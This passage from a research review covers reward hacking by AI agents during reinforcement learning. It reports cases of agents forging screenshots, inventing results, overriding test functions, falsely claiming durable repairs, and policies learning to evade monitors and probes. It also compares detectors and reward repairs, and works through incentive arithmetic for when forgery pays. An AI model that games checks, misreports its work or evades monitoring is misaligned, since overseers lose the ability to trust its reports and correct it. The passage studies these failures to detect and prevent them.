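Most of these mistakes would teach a policy nothing, because 88% to 96% of the rejected valid solutions in the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from checkers that rejected everything. A group with eight zeros produces no update, so these checkers only waste training time. Conformity would come from the remaining cases, in which a checker accepts one kind of solution and not another. The study trained no policy, so how strongly conformity would appear can only be inferred. Learning to write currencies in one notation would do little harm, but learning to avoid lookups would make a policy serve customers worse.

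Human-written checkers also had defects. Before building the benchmark, the researchers screened the official checkers for 267 tasks from established benchmarks and dropped 45 tasks whose checkers had confirmed defects. For 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passed. A policy trained on those tasks could earn reward for work that no test had checked.

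### Forged evidence

When the state of a machine is hard to check directly, a grader may ask the agent to submit evidence, such as a screenshot of the finished page. The agent then controls what the grader sees. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 long desktop tasks that require both the graphical interface and the command line. Many of the tasks ask for screenshots. The instructions prohibited every agent from drawing fake ones. An agent that could not capture a screenshot could leave a short note instead and lose only that item's points.

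Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 failed in 1,735 of 2,209 runs, and Li and colleagues classed 35.2% of these failures as reward hacking. In half of those cases, or 17.6% of all failures, the agent drew images with code and presented them as captured or rendered in a real application. Other agents wrote expected measurements straight into their results, or passed off crops of one screenshot as several different views. Reward hacking was most common in GPT-5.5, where it made up 46% of failures.

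The judge behind these figures inspected the files and the trajectory, and gave a run zero if it found strong evidence of forgery. This full judge passed 33.3% of GPT-5.5's runs, while a judge that saw only the submitted files passed 53.5%. Forgery does not explain all of the difference, because the full judge also scored things the other judge could not see, such as tool use. The full judge was also GPT-5.5, though the researchers spot-checked its verdicts.

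Li and colleagues suggest that scoring rules tend to punish a missing item more than an implausible one. The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an item is worth a share ℓ of the score and the agent can't produce it honestly. If it admits this, it earns 1 − ℓ. If it forges the item, the grader detects the forgery with probability c. When a detected forgery costs only the points for that item, the expected score is

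1 − cℓ

which is higher than 1 − ℓ unless the grader catches every forgery. When detection reduces the whole score to zero, the expected score is 1 − c, and forging pays only if c is smaller than ℓ. For an item worth a fifth of the score, the grader would then have to catch more than one forgery in five to make honesty the better choice. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the grader is a program that looks for a file or a model that looks at a picture. WeaveBench trained no agents, so it can't show whether rewards like these taught the forging.

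### Does checker gaming stay in the work?

In the clearest cases in this section, policies exploited checkers by submitting wrong programs, lists in place of rules, or copied fixes, and what they wrote about the work did not affect their reward. The habits that judges taught in the previous section, such as headings, self-praise and long lists of points, mostly concerned presentation.

Several cases don't fit this pattern. The judges that accepted a lone symbol rewarded agents for giving no answer, and the chat model that refused a writing task and then praised its refusal had also stopped doing the work. A programmatic checker that accepts only one notation would teach agents how to present their answers, and more firmly than most judges would, because any other notation earns nothing. The agent that invented its accuracy figures used a report to deceive a program.

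Whether the agent wrote what the grader reads is a better guide than the type of grader. Code that runs a program on hidden inputs tests how the program behaves, while code that looks for a number in a file the agent wrote reads a claim, as a judge does when it reads a closing message. Sun and colleagues' rule against counting claims as evidence would also have stopped the invented figures.

The scale of the reward also affects which shortcuts an agent can gain from. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a shortcut helps only when it replaces the work, because correct work already earns the full reward. That helps explain why Helff and colleagues and Thaman both found shortcuts concentrated on hard tasks. Under a graded score, whether from a judge or a program, an agent can also gain by adding a shortcut to work it has done. For example, a score based on measured speed can always go higher, so a policy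 could gain from distorting the measurement even when its code is correct.

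## Which kind of gaming is easier to detect?

Gaming raises the reward, so the reward alone cannot reveal it. Detecting it takes other evidence, which depends on who is looking and when. During training, a developer can look for changes across thousands of attempts from successive versions of the policy. After training, the developer can test the model on new tasks and compare it with the version training started from. A user who receives one report has only that report and perhaps a log of what the agent did.

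A detector can work well in one of these situations and badly in another. A monitor is a program or model that looks for gaming and flags the attempts it suspects. Its recall is the share of gamed attempts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest attempts that it flags. Take a monitor with a recall of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. If 1% of the 256 attempts in a training step are gamed, it flags on average

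256 × 0.01 × 0.67 = 1.7 gamed attempts

256 × 0.99 × 0.035 = 8.9 honest attempts

The monitor then raises 11 flags per step, and five in six are wrong. If gaming spreads to 30% of attempts, the monitor flags about 51 gamed attempts and 6 honest ones. A developer would notice the jump to 57 flags per step even without trusting any single flag. A user with one flagged report can't see that trend, and needs to know how common false reports are to judge how much to trust the flag.

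### Reading the log of a judged run

Because the preferences in CHERRL are planted, researchers know roughly when the gaming began and can use it to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for this moment in a training log. For each sampled attempt, it gets the step number, prompt, response, overall score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent, which can read files and run Python, compares early responses with late ones, guesses what changed, measures how often the suspected feature appears, and then narrows down the step at which the feature began rising sharply. If the evidence supports none of its guesses, it doesn't flag the run.

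The table compares its answers with those of a simpler monitor that also uses Qwen3.5-plus. The simpler monitor reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, together with the policy's reasoning, and judges each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset (plausible range) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
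| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

The agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounts for 82 of them, and its true onset is uncertain by more than 82 steps. On the other five runs, the agent was off by fewer than eight steps on average.

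The fixed monitor missed the gaming in all three health runs, even when it was shown the score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the monitor not comparing responses over time, since a single response can look fluent and normal. For example, a warm closing line suits a medical answer and becomes suspicious only when most high-scoring answers have one. But the monitor also read only 48 responses from each run, so sparse sampling may explain some of its misses.

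A general-purpose coding agent running on the same model and the same files found the gaming in every run, with a total error of 198 steps, so both the search procedure and the model helped. Finding when gaming begins is easier than naming its cause. In the lexical run on instructions, one general-purpose agent running on Claude Haiku placed the onset only 34 steps late but described the gaming as length optimization. Most of the other detectors named the word "empower", which the biased judge rewarded.

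All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming. The agent also worked on finished logs, where it could compare the start of a run with its end, which a developer watching a live run at step 100 can't do.

People can see these features reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the paper's authors labeled the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without seeing the step or the reward. Any two of them gave the same label 85% of the time, and in 34 of the 35 responses without a unanimous label, the labels differed by only one level. However, they had a definition of each feature, which a developer who suspects an unknown preference would not have.

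### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge, called the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy behaves when it sees only the prompt, as in training, with how it behaves when its system prompt also contains the grader's rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts from the policy that sees the rubric. The same policy then scores every response twice, with the rubric in view and without it. The score ℓ is the average log-probability per token, which is higher when the policy finds the text more natural. The gap is

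Δ = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

The log-probability gap (without the rubric minus with it) is negative on average, because responses written with the rubric in view are more likely when the policy sees it. If the mean log-probability per token, ℓ, is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. The gap shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it.

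In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's reward, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the position of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, which is an approximate match because 100 steps is four evaluation intervals. The training judge's reward always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, even in the weak-judge runs, where the panel's reward peaked mid-training, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop. The same pattern appeared with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

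Computing the gap takes 3,000 sampled responses per checkpoint and two scoring passes by the policy. The panel has three frontier models judge every criterion. That comes to about 23,000 verdicts per checkpoint if each prompt has about 26 criteria, the average in the sample of RubricHub rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed.

The gap can close without the answers getting better. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, while frontier judges without a rubric came to prefer the untrained model. The gap measures how far the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric leaves something out. It also doesn't identify the behavior that took over when progress stopped.

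### Checking one report against the record

A user can often check an agent's report against the record of what it did. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do this. It compares each checkable claim in a complete report with the trajectory that came before it, then returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found in claims that users challenged.

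They tested it on 419 of the coding-agent reports they had labeled by hand. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model with the same records scored about 13 points lower when asked only to find any unfaithful claims, without being told which discrepancies to look for.

The labels come from the same records that the detector reads. One author labeled each report and another verified the labels, leaving claims unresolved when the records could not settle them. The score therefore measures how well a model compares a report with its log when the log contains the answer. A false report takes more work to sort out once a user has acted on it. In sessions where a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time.

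The result also suggests that a judge with access to the records could often catch false claims during training instead of rewarding them.

Sometimes the log supports a false claim. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks repairing live software systems, such as a chat service that had become very slow to deliver messages. In a side experiment, a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had run a test that passed in the second before the fault returned. A model comparing the report with the log would have found a passing test that supported the claim. The benchmark's outcome checks, which measured the service itself after the agent stopped, failed all 11 attempts.

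### Monitors across three environments

The most direct evidence on checker gaming comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which also includes two environments with judged rewards. In each, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote single responses without tools or a reasoning trace.

In the coding environment, the reward comes from unit tests, and the prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests. If the policy defines its own run_tests, that version replaces the real one and the solution passes. In the medical environment, a judge compares the answer with a physician's. The user also suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time, and a wrong answer that agrees with the user still earns half the reward. In the biography environment, the policy earns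 reward for the number of factual claims, the share that are true, and overall quality. The number of claims counts double, and the policy learns to invent facts.

The researchers tested two kinds of monitor. One is a language model that reads the prompt and response for signs of reward hacking. The other is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations and was trained on data about related behaviors, such as deception, rather than the hacks themselves. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a hack above an honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

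| Reward and hack | Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests; replaced test function | Qwen3 235B | 0.82 | 67% | 3.5% |
| Unit tests; replaced test function | Kimi K2.5 | 0.91 | 87% | 4.7% |
| Unit tests; replaced test function | Probe | 0.84 | 51% | 9.6% |
| Judge; agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | Qwen3 235B | 0.69 | 14% | 3.2% |
| Judge; agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | Probe | 0.65 | 18% | 10.4% |
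| Judge; invented biographical facts | Qwen3 235B | 0.66 | 29% | 25.4% |
| Judge; invented biographical facts | Probe | 0.68 | 62% | 27.1% |

On these figures, gaming a checker is much easier to spot than gaming a judge. The Qwen3 monitor caught two thirds of the coding hacks and one in seven of the medical ones, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Its biography figures rest on only 93 responses. But the hacks differ in more than the reward, since a replaced test function is visible in the code, while an invented date looks like any other date. Probes trained on examples of the hack itself closed most of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.98 for code, 0.91 for medicine and 0.92 for biographies. Developers can only train such a probe after finding the hack and labeling examples of it.

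In the medical environment, Qwen3 235B served as both labeler and monitor. To label each answer, it compared it with the physician's answer and the user's suggestion, and people agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. As a monitor, the same model read the response without those two references and did little better than guessing.

In the biography environment, a developer could have found the gaming without a monitor, simply by plotting the parts of the reward separately. The total reward rose steadily during training. The score for the number of claims rose from 0.30 to 0.96, but the score for their accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

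### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

A developer who can detect gaming will want to punish it. In the coding environment, a solution that passes earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and the researchers took away 3 points whenever the monitor flagged a response. Most runs still ended in hacking. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The expected rewards are

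hack: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3f

so honest work pays better only if r − f > 1 − p. When hacking took off, the policy was solving about 35% of problems, so r − f had to exceed 0.65. The Qwen3 monitor starts at 0.64 and the probe at 0.41. The harder the tasks, the closer to perfect the monitor has to be, which adds to the earlier reasons why gaming spreads on hard problems.

The policy then made the monitors less accurate. Against the probe, it first moved toward hacks that the probe already tended to miss, then shifted its internal activations so that the probe missed more. Against the Qwen3 monitor, hacks increasingly came with an explanation after the code (29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs) or with test results printed under tidy labels (21%, compared with 5%). The monitor had instructions to ignore such justifications, but it was slightly less accurate on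 responses that contained them.

The associations are very weak, so these habits explain only a little of the evasion. The strongest sign of a missed hack was a response that began directly with code, and such responses became less common under monitoring. Still, adding a judge to the unit-test reward encouraged some of the presentational habits that judged rewards teach.

To isolate the effect of evasion, the researchers also simulated monitors that returned the correct answer except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. The policy can't exploit random errors, because they have no pattern. Before training, the probe had scored 76% and the Qwen3 monitor 86%, but the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, so the distribution of errors mattered more than their number.

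Light or rare penalties from the monitor did not stop the hacking. Heavier penalties suppressed it more often but led to more evasion of the probes, and with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended up writing almost only wrong answers. The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. With probes, screening prevented the shift in activations, but the policy could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening did not help with language-model monitors.

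In the judged environments, monitoring worked better when the researchers combined easier tasks, a lower threshold for flagging, and either a stronger language model or, for probes, screening. In the medical environment, both kinds of monitor then reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the language-model monitor almost eliminated invented facts, but the probe barely reduced them.

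The improved medical probe flagged 75% of hacks but also 48% of honest answers, which makes it useless to a user as a detector. As a training signal, it cut the hacking rate by 22.4 points and lowered performance by only 1.2 points, because dropping an honest answer from one update does little harm.

### Four judges on the same transcripts

After a model is trained, a developer can ask a strong model to read its transcripts and flag those that contain gaming. Fu and colleagues did this for 3,000 trials of ten current agents on their repair tasks. A program decided whether each repair had succeeded, and four language models separately rated every transcript for reward hacking from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as suspicious, for example because the agent had looked for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more counted as an exploit, such as deliberately passing off a temporary recovery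 as a durable fix.

All four models scored 2,272 of the trials. Their providers refused most of the others, probably because some of the work resembles hacking a computer system. The 2,272 trials may therefore leave out some of the most questionable behavior.

| Judge | Trials refused, of 3,000 | Suspicious or worse, of 2,272 | Exploits, of 2,272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 138 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
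| Claude Opus 5.5 | 696 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The share of trials judged suspicious ranged from about one in seven to two in three, depending on the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67 across pairs of judges. The judges agreed better on which trials were more suspicious. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.20, but their scores ranked the trials in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85. They mostly disagreed about how suspicious a trial had to be to count. Such scores can help a developer decide which transcripts to read first, but they can't establish how often an agent cheats. Fu and colleagues do not claim that any of the four judges is the most accurate.

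Results are easier to check than intent. The grading program for these tasks restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks whether the repair is still in place. In 782 failed trials, the agent's change was in place when it declared the work finished but did not last. These tests show that the user's system would have broken again, but not whether the agent knew that.

### The type of reward or the availability of a second check?

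Many people expect checker gaming to be easier to detect than judge gaming. They reason that a policy that fools one test suite will clearly fail a better one, whereas judge gaming develops gradually and a second judge may have the same weakness as the first.

Much of the evidence suggests that gaming is easier to detect under programmatic rewards than under judged ones. Helff and colleagues exposed shortcuts by renaming the trains in their puzzles, which required only a second run of the same checker. Under judged rewards, three of the six gamed CHERRL models scored no lower on Arena-Hard than the model trained on the same prompts without a bonus, so an ordinary judge-based benchmark would not have revealed the gaming in those three.

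The weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared also made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, which may limit how many errors a second judge can catch. On medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong one 4.8%. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly credit the same criterion less than 1% of the time. If the weak judge also made all of the strong judge's errors, the figure would be 4.8%, and the second check would miss nearly half of the weak judge's errors. A similar mix of errors doesn't prove that the judges err on the same answers, but it suggests that the first figure is too low.

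The monitoring experiments measure the judges' shared weakness more directly. After the policy learned to evade the Qwen3 monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three judges that the policy had never trained against. These estimates are rough because they cover only three runs. But the runs were coding tasks with a programmatic reward, and adding more judges would have done little to expose that gaming. Running the real tests under a different function name exposes all of it, because that check is a program the policy couldn't influence.

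Judge gaming can be sudden or obvious. In four of the six gamed CHERRL runs, the plausible range for when gaming began was under 15 steps wide. A policy that answers every math problem with a lone bracket is obvious to anyone who reads the log, and a simple length check would flag it. A policy that refuses to write an essay and then praises its refusal is also obvious to a reader, even though that output kept fooling the reference judge.

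Checker gaming can be hard to see. Fu and colleagues cite a study by You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, which found that 7.8% of all SWE-bench patches count as correct although they fail the developers' own tests. Such a patch need not look like cheating. Adding tests helps only partly, because many of the programs that Zhang's extra tests rejected were not clearly wrong, and a copied fix passes every test.

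Whether an independent check was available explains these cases better than the type of reward does. A check is independent if its errors are not correlated with the reward's errors and the policy cannot influence it. A judged reward on trivia questions has such a check because a program can look for the reference answer, which is how Su could tell that the judge was accepting wrong answers. False work reports can be checked when the log or the final state is available. Medical answers can be checked when a physician has already answered the question, and the Qwen3 monitor shows how much is lost without that answer. For the quality of an essay or a research plan, there may be no independent check except people's opinions.

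The common view is therefore right in many cases, though the type of reward is only indirectly the reason. Developers use programmatic rewards mainly on tasks where a program can recognize a good result, and on those tasks they can usually write a second program for auditing. A developer who uses a judge on such a task, perhaps because writing checkers takes a lot of work, can still write a checker for a sample of attempts and use it only for auditing.

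A check can also lose its independence. A monitor that works before training gets worse once its verdicts affect the reward, and a second test suite presumably would too if it had gaps that the policy could reuse. At least one check should therefore stay out of training. The table lists the main behaviors and, for each, the signal that is easiest to collect among those the evidence supports.

| Behavior | Cause | Signal that exposes it | Cost of the signal |
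|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol or empty answer | Judge accepts text with no solution in it | Length of high-scoring answers, or reading a few of them | Almost nothing |
| Self-praise, stock phrases, fixed layout | Judge's style preference | Comparison of early and late responses | One agent session on the saved log, or some hours of reading |
| Brief mentions that earn partial credit | Weak judge applies criteria loosely | Self-internalization gap, or a panel of stronger judges | 3,000 sampled responses per checkpoint, or about 23,000 verdicts |
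| Longer answers that cover more and contain more errors | Rubric hardly penalizes anything | Comparison with the untrained model without the rubric | Expert readers, since judges can disagree |
| Invented facts | Reward for the number of claims | Separate curves for each part of the reward | Nothing beyond logging |
| False claim in a work report | Grader that credits claims, or earlier training | Comparison of each claim with the trajectory | One long model call per report, and access to the log |
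| Repair that does not last | Agent or grader checks only once | Restart, then a second check of the system | Minutes of machine time per attempt |
| Replaced test function | Agent's code can override the checker | Real tests under a different function name | One extra test run per attempt |
| Listed answers in place of a rule | Checker tests only the given examples | Same puzzle with the names changed | One extra checker run per attempt |
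| Wrong program that looks ordinary | Tests miss the bug | More tests, and a review of the programs they reject | Writing the tests, and reading many disputed cases |
| Copied fix | Answer is within the agent's reach | Reading the trajectory, or a rerun in a sealed environment | A reviewer's time, or a second full run |

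## Do the habits go away when the reward is repaired?

If a flaw in the reward taught an agent a habit, an agent trained from the same starting point under a repaired reward should not acquire it. Repairing the reward therefore tests what caused the habit. The repairs described so far gave mixed results. Patching one loophole barely delayed a takeover, training with a stronger judge still produced long answers, and policies learned to evade monitors that penalized them. Su's shorter judge instructions may have ended one habit, but that habit had appeared in only one run.

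The test works best when training starts over. Suppose a developer repairs the reward in the middle of a run, when a share h of attempts already show the habit, and the reward accepts the other attempts at a rate a. The repaired reward never accepts the habit, so f = 0, and the earlier expression f − q becomes

expected advantage of the habit ∝ −(1 − h)a

With a = 0.4, this is −0.2 when half the attempts show the habit and −0.02 when 95% do. When all of them do, every attempt fails, so the group produces no update and the habit stays even though the flaw that caused it has been repaired. A habit that persists after a mid-run repair may therefore still have come from the flaw.

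### A judge that accepted code as an answer

Meta researchers removed one such habit from an agent that uses tools. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks in a simulated smartphone. A verifier checks each action that changes the phone's state against a reference list. Code checks the parts that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge compares free text, such as the body of a message, with the reference text.

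In the benchmark's search tasks, the agent looks something up and tells the user the answer. The verifier examines only that message, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the judge reads it. When the researchers used the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill these messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, asked to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, the agent wrote that it had counted the events, added a heading for the answer, and then wrote a long chain of nested conditions in template syntax. The judge accepted the message, although it contained no meaningful information.

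In follow-up experiments, Froger and colleagues added the same style check to every task, and they report that it stopped this behavior and prevented further reward hacking. This supports the view that the agent learned the habit because of the judge's weakness. However, they don't report hacking rates before or after the repair, or its effect on the agent's success rate. The added check is also a model's judgment, so it takes more computation and could have its own exploitable weaknesses.

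The verifier's accuracy on ordinary runs would not have revealed the problem. On 450 hand-labeled runs, it agreed with people 98% of the time, compared with 72% for the same Llama model judging everything alone. The published precision and recall imply that the model alone accepted about a third of the failed runs, while the verifier accepted fewer than 1%. But these runs came from testing various models on the benchmark, apparently without training them against the verifier, so they were unlikely to contain the exploit.

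### Changing the criteria at every step

The style check targeted an exploit the researchers had already seen. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a repair that does not require knowing the exploit in advance in *Rubric Dropout*. They argue that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so one template can earn credit on all of them. Their method discards a random share f of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

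The study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to write single answers to medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the proxy judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold judge) both graded the models' answers to separate benchmark questions. Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two judges' scores. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the proxy judge credits and the gold judge rejects. The table compares training without dropout to training with about half the criteria dropped, with results averaged over steps 400 to 600.

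| Model and subject | Gold judge's score | Proxy-gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 | 40.4 → 37.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 | 37.3 → 29.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 | 47.1 → 41.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 46.7 → 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 | 57.6 → 55.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 | 48.3 → 44.1 |

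With dropout, the overclaim fraction fell by 2 to 8 points in every row, but even in the best case the training judge wrongly credited almost 30% of the criteria. On science questions, the 8B model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the decline. Dropout made little difference to the peak, which on medical questions was 31.2 without it and 31.5 with it. A developer could have done nearly as well on those questions by stopping the ordinary run at its peak, but would have needed the expensive judge to find the peak.

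Yang and colleagues' own analysis suggests why the repair is only partial. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let δₖ be the difference between an answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average verdict. Before scaling, the answer's advantage is u = Σ wₖδₖ. Over many random selections of criteria, its

average = (1 − f)u

variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

GRPO's normalization removes the factor 1 − f. On this analysis, dropout therefore leaves the average reward for a flaw unchanged and only makes the reward noisier.

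The noise affects some habits more than others. Suppose two answers both have u = 10, δ = 1 throughout, and half the criteria are dropped. The first answer gets all of its advantage from one criterion of weight 10, and the second from ten criteria of weight 1. Both average 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Dropout should therefore discourage tricks that satisfy one heavy criterion more than long answers that collect a little credit from many. Yang and colleagues present this analysis as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

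The style of answers did change with dropout. Late in training without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. With dropout, answers stayed more varied. Their average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's word choices are, was 0.347 on science questions, compared with 0.295 without dropout. Entropy does not measure padding, so it is unclear how much padding remained.

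Some rubrics have several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria overlap, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three half the time, and it scored better than random dropping for every model size in both subjects. When Yang and colleagues instead gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, the 8B model's medical overclaim fraction rose to 42.2% and its gold score fell to 27.0. Dropping 60% of the criteria also lowered the gold score slightly. These comparisons use one run per condition.

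### Correcting for average error

Another kind of repair keeps the judge and adjusts the reward for its known error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained UI-TARS, an agent that operates desktop applications from screenshots. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model read the instruction and the final screenshot and returned a verdict r of 1 or 0. Let e₊ be the share of successes it rejects and e₋ the share of failures it accepts, both estimated on separate labeled tasks. The corrected reward is

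r̂ = (r − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

The published figures for Linux imply that the judge rejected 52% of successes and accepted 25% of failures. The corrected reward is +3.3 for an acceptance and −1.1 for a rejection. A real success then earns an average of 0.48 × 3.3 − 0.52 × 1.1, or about 1, and a failure earns about 0.

Averaged over benchmarks for macOS, Windows and Linux, agents trained with the corrected reward had a success rate 12.6 percentage points higher than the untrained agent and 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the raw verdicts. These figures come from training a separate model for each operating system. According to the paper's conclusion, training on raw verdicts slightly hurt performance on the Linux benchmark, but the results table shows that it raised the success rate there too, from 28.3% to at least 38.5%.

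The study measured success rates but not habits, so it can't show whether the corrected agents made fewer false claims. Its dataset includes logs of the fine-tuned agents' actions and reasoning, so someone could count the false claims without further training.

There is also reason to doubt that the correction removes any habit, because it subtracts the same constant from every verdict and multiplies the result by the same number. Under GRPO this would change nothing, because normalization cancels both steps. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a separate model, so the scale of the reward can affect training in practice.

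When one model was trained on all three operating systems, the correction could shift emphasis between them because each system had its own error rates, but the average gain over raw verdicts was only 1.6 points. The gain was larger with a separate model for each system, where the correction amounts to a single rescaling. Run-to-run variation could explain part of that larger gain, since the researchers report only one success rate per setup.

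The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kind of error on every failure, and gaming breaks this assumption. If the policy finds a wrong result that the Linux judge accepts 90% of the time, the expected reward is

raw: 0.90, compared with 0.48 for a real success

corrected: (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.23 = 2.8, compared with 1 for a real success

In both cases, the exploit earns more reward than doing the work. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

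### Judges that look for evidence

A judge can make fewer errors if it gathers its own evidence. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent to inspect the phone or computer after the first agent stops. If the task was to take two photos, a reasoning model prompts the second agent to look in the gallery for new photos, then compares what it found with a summary of what the first agent did.

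The table shows how the system scores against the benchmark's own verdicts as parts are added one at a time. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

| System | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the record only | 88.8% | 16% | 6% |
| Adds probing with a generic question | 89.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Adds probes planned for each task | 91.4% | 4% | 13% |
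| Adds comparison of summarized claims | 93.1% | 7% | 6% |
| Adds repeated probing | 94.8% | 5% | 5% |

Probing cut the rate at which the judge accepted failed attempts by about two thirds. In the earlier example, where 40% of 256 attempts end in a false claim of success, rewarded false claims would fall from about 17 per step to 6 if the judge accepted them at its average rate. They would still not be rare, so training would continue to reinforce them.

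Each verdict costs about $0.06, so judging alone would cost about $4,600 for a run of 300 steps with 256 attempts each. Probing also takes time on the device, averaging 6.2 steps on one benchmark, compared with 14.7 for the tasks themselves. Dai and colleagues used the system only to choose among several attempts at test time and left reinforcement learning for later, so their results don't show which habits it would remove. They suggest using the same model as both policy and inspector, so that each improves the other. But the inspector could then share the policy's mistakes, and the check would lose its independence.

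In *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an agent that operates Android apps supplies the evidence for its own evaluation. It ends each task by submitting a message and a list of step numbers. The system retrieves the action and the tool's response at each of those steps, and a judge bases its verdict on these records and the message. The agent can't rewrite a record, but it can take extra actions to produce better proof, such as opening a list to show that a new entry is there. The judge is instructed not to assume anything the evidence doesn't show.

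With this method, agents learned during training to submit about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average, take fewer turns and write shorter responses. The researchers penalized large submissions partly to stop agents from overwhelming the judge, which is how the agent in Gaia2 earned its false rewards. The Llama model, which acted without reasoning first, developed a new habit of submitting only the last screen. Cai and colleagues argue that this screen may prove little if the agent has already left the relevant page.

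The researchers did not measure false claims. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 26.8% to 36.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 30.2% to 30.4%. The researchers did not train a comparison agent with an ordinary trajectory judge, so the gains can't be attributed to the evidence. The shorter trajectories are also hard to interpret, because the agents went through the same 726 tasks twice and the researchers saw signs of overfitting.

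### Making a false claim cost something

SmartSnap's reward also leaves an incentive to claim success falsely. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence shows that it failed, and another 0.8 if it claims success and the judge agrees. An agent that knows it failed can therefore expect

if it admits failure: 0.2

if it claims success: 0.2 + 0.8f

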